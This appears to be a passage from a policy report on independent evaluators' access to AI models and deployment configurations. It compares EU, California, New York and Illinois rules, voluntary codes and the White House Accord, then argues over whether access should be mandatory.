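Readers could place some of this trust in a second evaluator. Anthropic could let another group read the full report and the evidence behind it. That group would publish only whether it agrees with METR's estimate and how much it would change the number. This would tell competitors almost nothing they couldn't already learn from METR's estimate. The shop could do the same more cheaply by paying another reviewer to spend a day on the few findings that depend on secret code.

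## What laws and standards require

An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has little recourse if the company narrows their access. A law can provide that recourse, but most laws so far give access to regulators and apply mostly to developers of large models. Neither the EU nor California, New York or Illinois gives independent evaluators a general right to see a deployer's system prompt or scaffold.

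| Instrument | Binding? | Who must provide access or information | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model evaluations | Yes | Developers of general-purpose models | The European Commission and experts it appoints |
| EU AI Act, supervision of products | Yes | Mainly companies that build products on their own models | The EU's AI Office |
| General-Purpose AI Code | Voluntary to sign | Developers of the most capable models | Outside evaluators they appoint |
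| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Yes | Very large online platforms and search engines | Regulators and vetted researchers |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Frontier developers | The public and the state (documents only) |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | The public and the state (documents only) |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors |
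| AEF-1 | No | Nobody, because evaluators adopt it | Not applicable |
| White House Accord | No | Six companies | An auditor that each company hires |

### The EU's power to evaluate models

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act, evaluate general-purpose models such as GPT and Claude. It can do so if a developer's documents don't show whether the developer complies with the Act, or to investigate a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other means, including source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that developers who refuse face fines. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

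The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. Access can extend to the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the evaluation. This helps keep the evaluator's tests secret, a protection OpenAI gives some testers voluntarily.

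To protect the company's secrets, the experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission must assess their security before appointing them. Under the Act, authorities must also request only the data they strictly need and delete them afterwards. A developer can object to an expert, giving reasons, but the Commission decides. At OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce's staff need the company's approval.

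When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the past 12 months. The most experienced evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, have had agreements with several developers in that time, so the Commission may have to trade some independence for experience.

The regulation also has a procedure for disputed secrecy claims in cases that could lead to a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify each claim, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe every redaction. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission wants to disclose something over an objection, it has to give a reasoned decision and at least a week's notice. No similar procedure covers evaluators who publish voluntary reports. When METR reported on Anthropic's research in November, Anthropic decided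 what to remove.

These rules apply to models, which the Act treats separately from the AI systems that companies build with them. The Commission may ask to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction with the model. That state could well include a developer's own system prompt. But the request goes to the model's developer, not to the shop with the refund agent, and the developer doesn't have the shop's scaffold.

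### The EU's power over products

Amendments to the Act in 2026 gave the AI Office more power over whole products. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the Office supervises AI systems whose model and product come from the same company or group, with exceptions such as systems that law enforcement authorities provide. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. ChatGPT, Claude Code and Grok all seem to fall under its supervision.

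Article 75a lets the Office order these companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. Such an order should cover system prompts, tools and scaffolds, though the article doesn't name them. Officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. The Office can also appoint outside auditors. Anyone who receives the information may use it only for the purposes of the Act.

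The Office can use these strong powers only to enforce the Act, which demands fairly little of most chatbots and coding agents. For example, an instruction that makes a coding agent careless probably doesn't break any of its rules. The strictest rules for products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. For an ordinary chatbot, the Office would mainly check that users know they are talking to an AI and that the product does nothing the Act prohibits.

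Because the shop rents its model, a national authority supervises it instead. Such authorities can demand information to check compliance, and they can see a high-risk system's source code if documents and tests have proved insufficient. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so an authority would seldom have grounds to read its scaffold.

If the shop used the rented model to decide who gets credit, the authority would have much more reason to investigate. If it then needed information that only the model's developer has, it could ask the AI Office, which must within 30 days supply whatever it considers relevant. This procedure helps when a product is split between two companies, but only regulators can use it, and only for high-risk systems.

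### The General-Purpose AI Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign when the Code came out. Developers who sign the safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They can skip the outside evaluation if a model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

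The Code calls for "appropriate" access and treats at least 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. It doesn't specify what "appropriate" means in practice, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their three access levels. In June 2026, the AI Office was still working out who counts as a qualified evaluator, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the question.

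The Code comes closer to covering deployment configurations than the Act's rules on models do. It lists the system prompt among the information evaluators should receive where appropriate. It also calls for tests to match how people will use the model, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. But developers make these commitments, and they can't hand over a customer's scaffold they have never seen. They could test with a typical scaffold, though the result might be a poor guide to any particular product.

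Developers who sign may leave sensitive commercial information out of the safety documents they publish. The developer and evaluator settle most other confidentiality questions in their contract.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what evaluators of configurations need. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and lets outside researchers get data that those companies would prefer to keep private. The procedure works like this:

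1. A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
2. If the application passes, the coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base sends the platform a reasoned request.
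3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously weaken its security or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide access.
4. The coordinator decides within another 15 days. A platform that still objects can ask for mediation or go to court.

The coordinator can require researchers to work in a secure computing environment instead of receiving a copy of the data. The Act's preamble states that a platform's commercial interests shouldn't lead it to refuse data the research needs.

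Under similar rules, the shop couldn't reject an evaluator just by calling its system prompt a trade secret. It would have to offer an alternative, such as a test endpoint or a reading room, and a regulator would judge whether the alternative was adequate. The evaluator could also complain to the regulator if the endpoint allowed only 50 conversations.

The EU has enforced Article 40. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The procedure for private data is newer and started only in October 2025.

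Article 40 is a limited model for auditing configurations. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health, so a faulty refund limit wouldn't qualify. Researchers get data but not the right to experiment on a private copy of a product. A researcher studying Grok on X could request records of its replies and perhaps its past system prompts, but couldn't insist on switching its filters off. The procedure is also slow for products whose prompts can change several times a month. A commercial auditor like O'Neil's company would probably not qualify as a research organisation.

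### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that involved none can meet this requirement by saying so.

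SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This is a sensible rule that evaluators could copy into their contracts. But no independent body routinely checks the redactions, and the law doesn't require developers to give evaluators system prompts, tools or scaffolds.

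New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. An incident report might show that a system prompt or tool caused a failure, but only after the failure. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to test anything.

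Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028, after which these developers can no longer avoid outside scrutiny by declining to invite evaluators.

Requiring a developer to hire an auditor doesn't determine which systems the auditor may run or read. An auditor could spend months reviewing the developer's procedures and interviewing staff without reading any product's configuration. Regulators and developers have until 2028 to agree on a better approach, such as reviewing a random sample of live configurations. Even then, the audits will cover large developers but not the many companies that build products on their models.

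### AEF-1 and the White House Accord

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for evaluators rather than companies. Adopting it is voluntary. SecureBio, which helped write it, explains in *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* how it meets the conditions, which fall into five areas:

- **Access and resources.** SecureBio tests models as close to their deployment configuration as possible, including tools, settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safeguards. If its access was insufficient, its public report has to say so.
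- **Conflicts of interest.** It sometimes accepts money to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses all funding.
- **Autonomy.** It chooses its methods and controls what its own reports conclude.
- **Transparency.** It states which configurations, scaffolds and tools it used.
- **Sensitive information.** Developers can point out confidential business information for redaction, but can't use redactions to hide bad results. SecureBio also states whether the redactions affect its conclusions.

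An evaluator who follows these rules can't make a company hand over its scaffold, but will tell readers if it didn't have the scaffold. The transparency rule exempts protected intellectual property, which could cover much of a secret configuration. A report might therefore disclose that an evaluator used the company's own scaffold without describing how it works.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of safety controls. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a board committee oversees the other three layers. President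 Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The Accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, which Desai (2026) complains about in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the complaint is fair, because two companies could both keep the promise while giving their auditors very different access. Anthropic has filled part of the gap for itself by saying that its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. The Accord covers controls during deployment, so an auditor could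 reasonably ask to see filters and tool permissions, but the company can refuse.

### Whether access should be mandatory

The main argument for requiring access is that companies with the most to hide are the most likely to refuse it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers currently decide who gets access and in what form. Voluntary access has also left large gaps, since most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index came without a safety evaluation of their own.

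A legal duty would also be fairer to companies that already cooperate, since their competitors would have to accept the same scrutiny. It could protect secrets better than a contract. A legislature can bind every evaluator to the same confidentiality rules, appoint someone to settle disputes and protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits. A single company cannot do any of this for the whole industry.

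Cost is a serious objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost up to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million but 30% for a shop that brings in $2 million. Desai warns that expensive assurance could shut out smaller companies. But a small deployer doesn't need an audit designed for a frontier developer, and a code review costing a few thousand dollars might be enough for the shop.

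If a law made thousands of companies send their configurations to outside evaluators, the evaluators would become attractive targets for attackers. Few evaluators are as careful as METR, and even METR had two near misses in 2026. A law could greatly reduce this security risk by requiring access without requiring copies. Companies would keep the files and let evaluators use a test endpoint or a reading room.

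The quality of the audits may be the hardest problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the same organisation warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company might answer a customer's lawsuit by pointing to an audit it passed, even if the auditor never saw the prompt that caused the harm. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents large developers, supports outside assessments only "where appropriate". That leaves the decision with the companies, although making a bad test compulsory would not help.

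These objections count more against a yearly audit of every product than against a duty to give access when a qualified evaluator has a good reason to ask. A law on access to configurations could use most of the Digital Services Act's procedure, but add a right to run tests and a faster timetable. It could start with products that can do serious harm, such as medical assistants and agents that move large sums of money, regardless of company size.

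Lawmakers would do better to create a general duty to provide what a test requires than to write a fixed list of files into the law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that evaluators can't easily predict every form of access they will need, and scaffolds change quickly enough to make a list out of date. A general duty would last longer, provided a regulator could settle arguments about what a test requires.

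Regulators also need funding. The EU's AI Office can recover the full cost of supervision from companies when they break the rules. Under a similar arrangement, a small company would not have to pay for an investigation that found nothing wrong, but taxpayers would.
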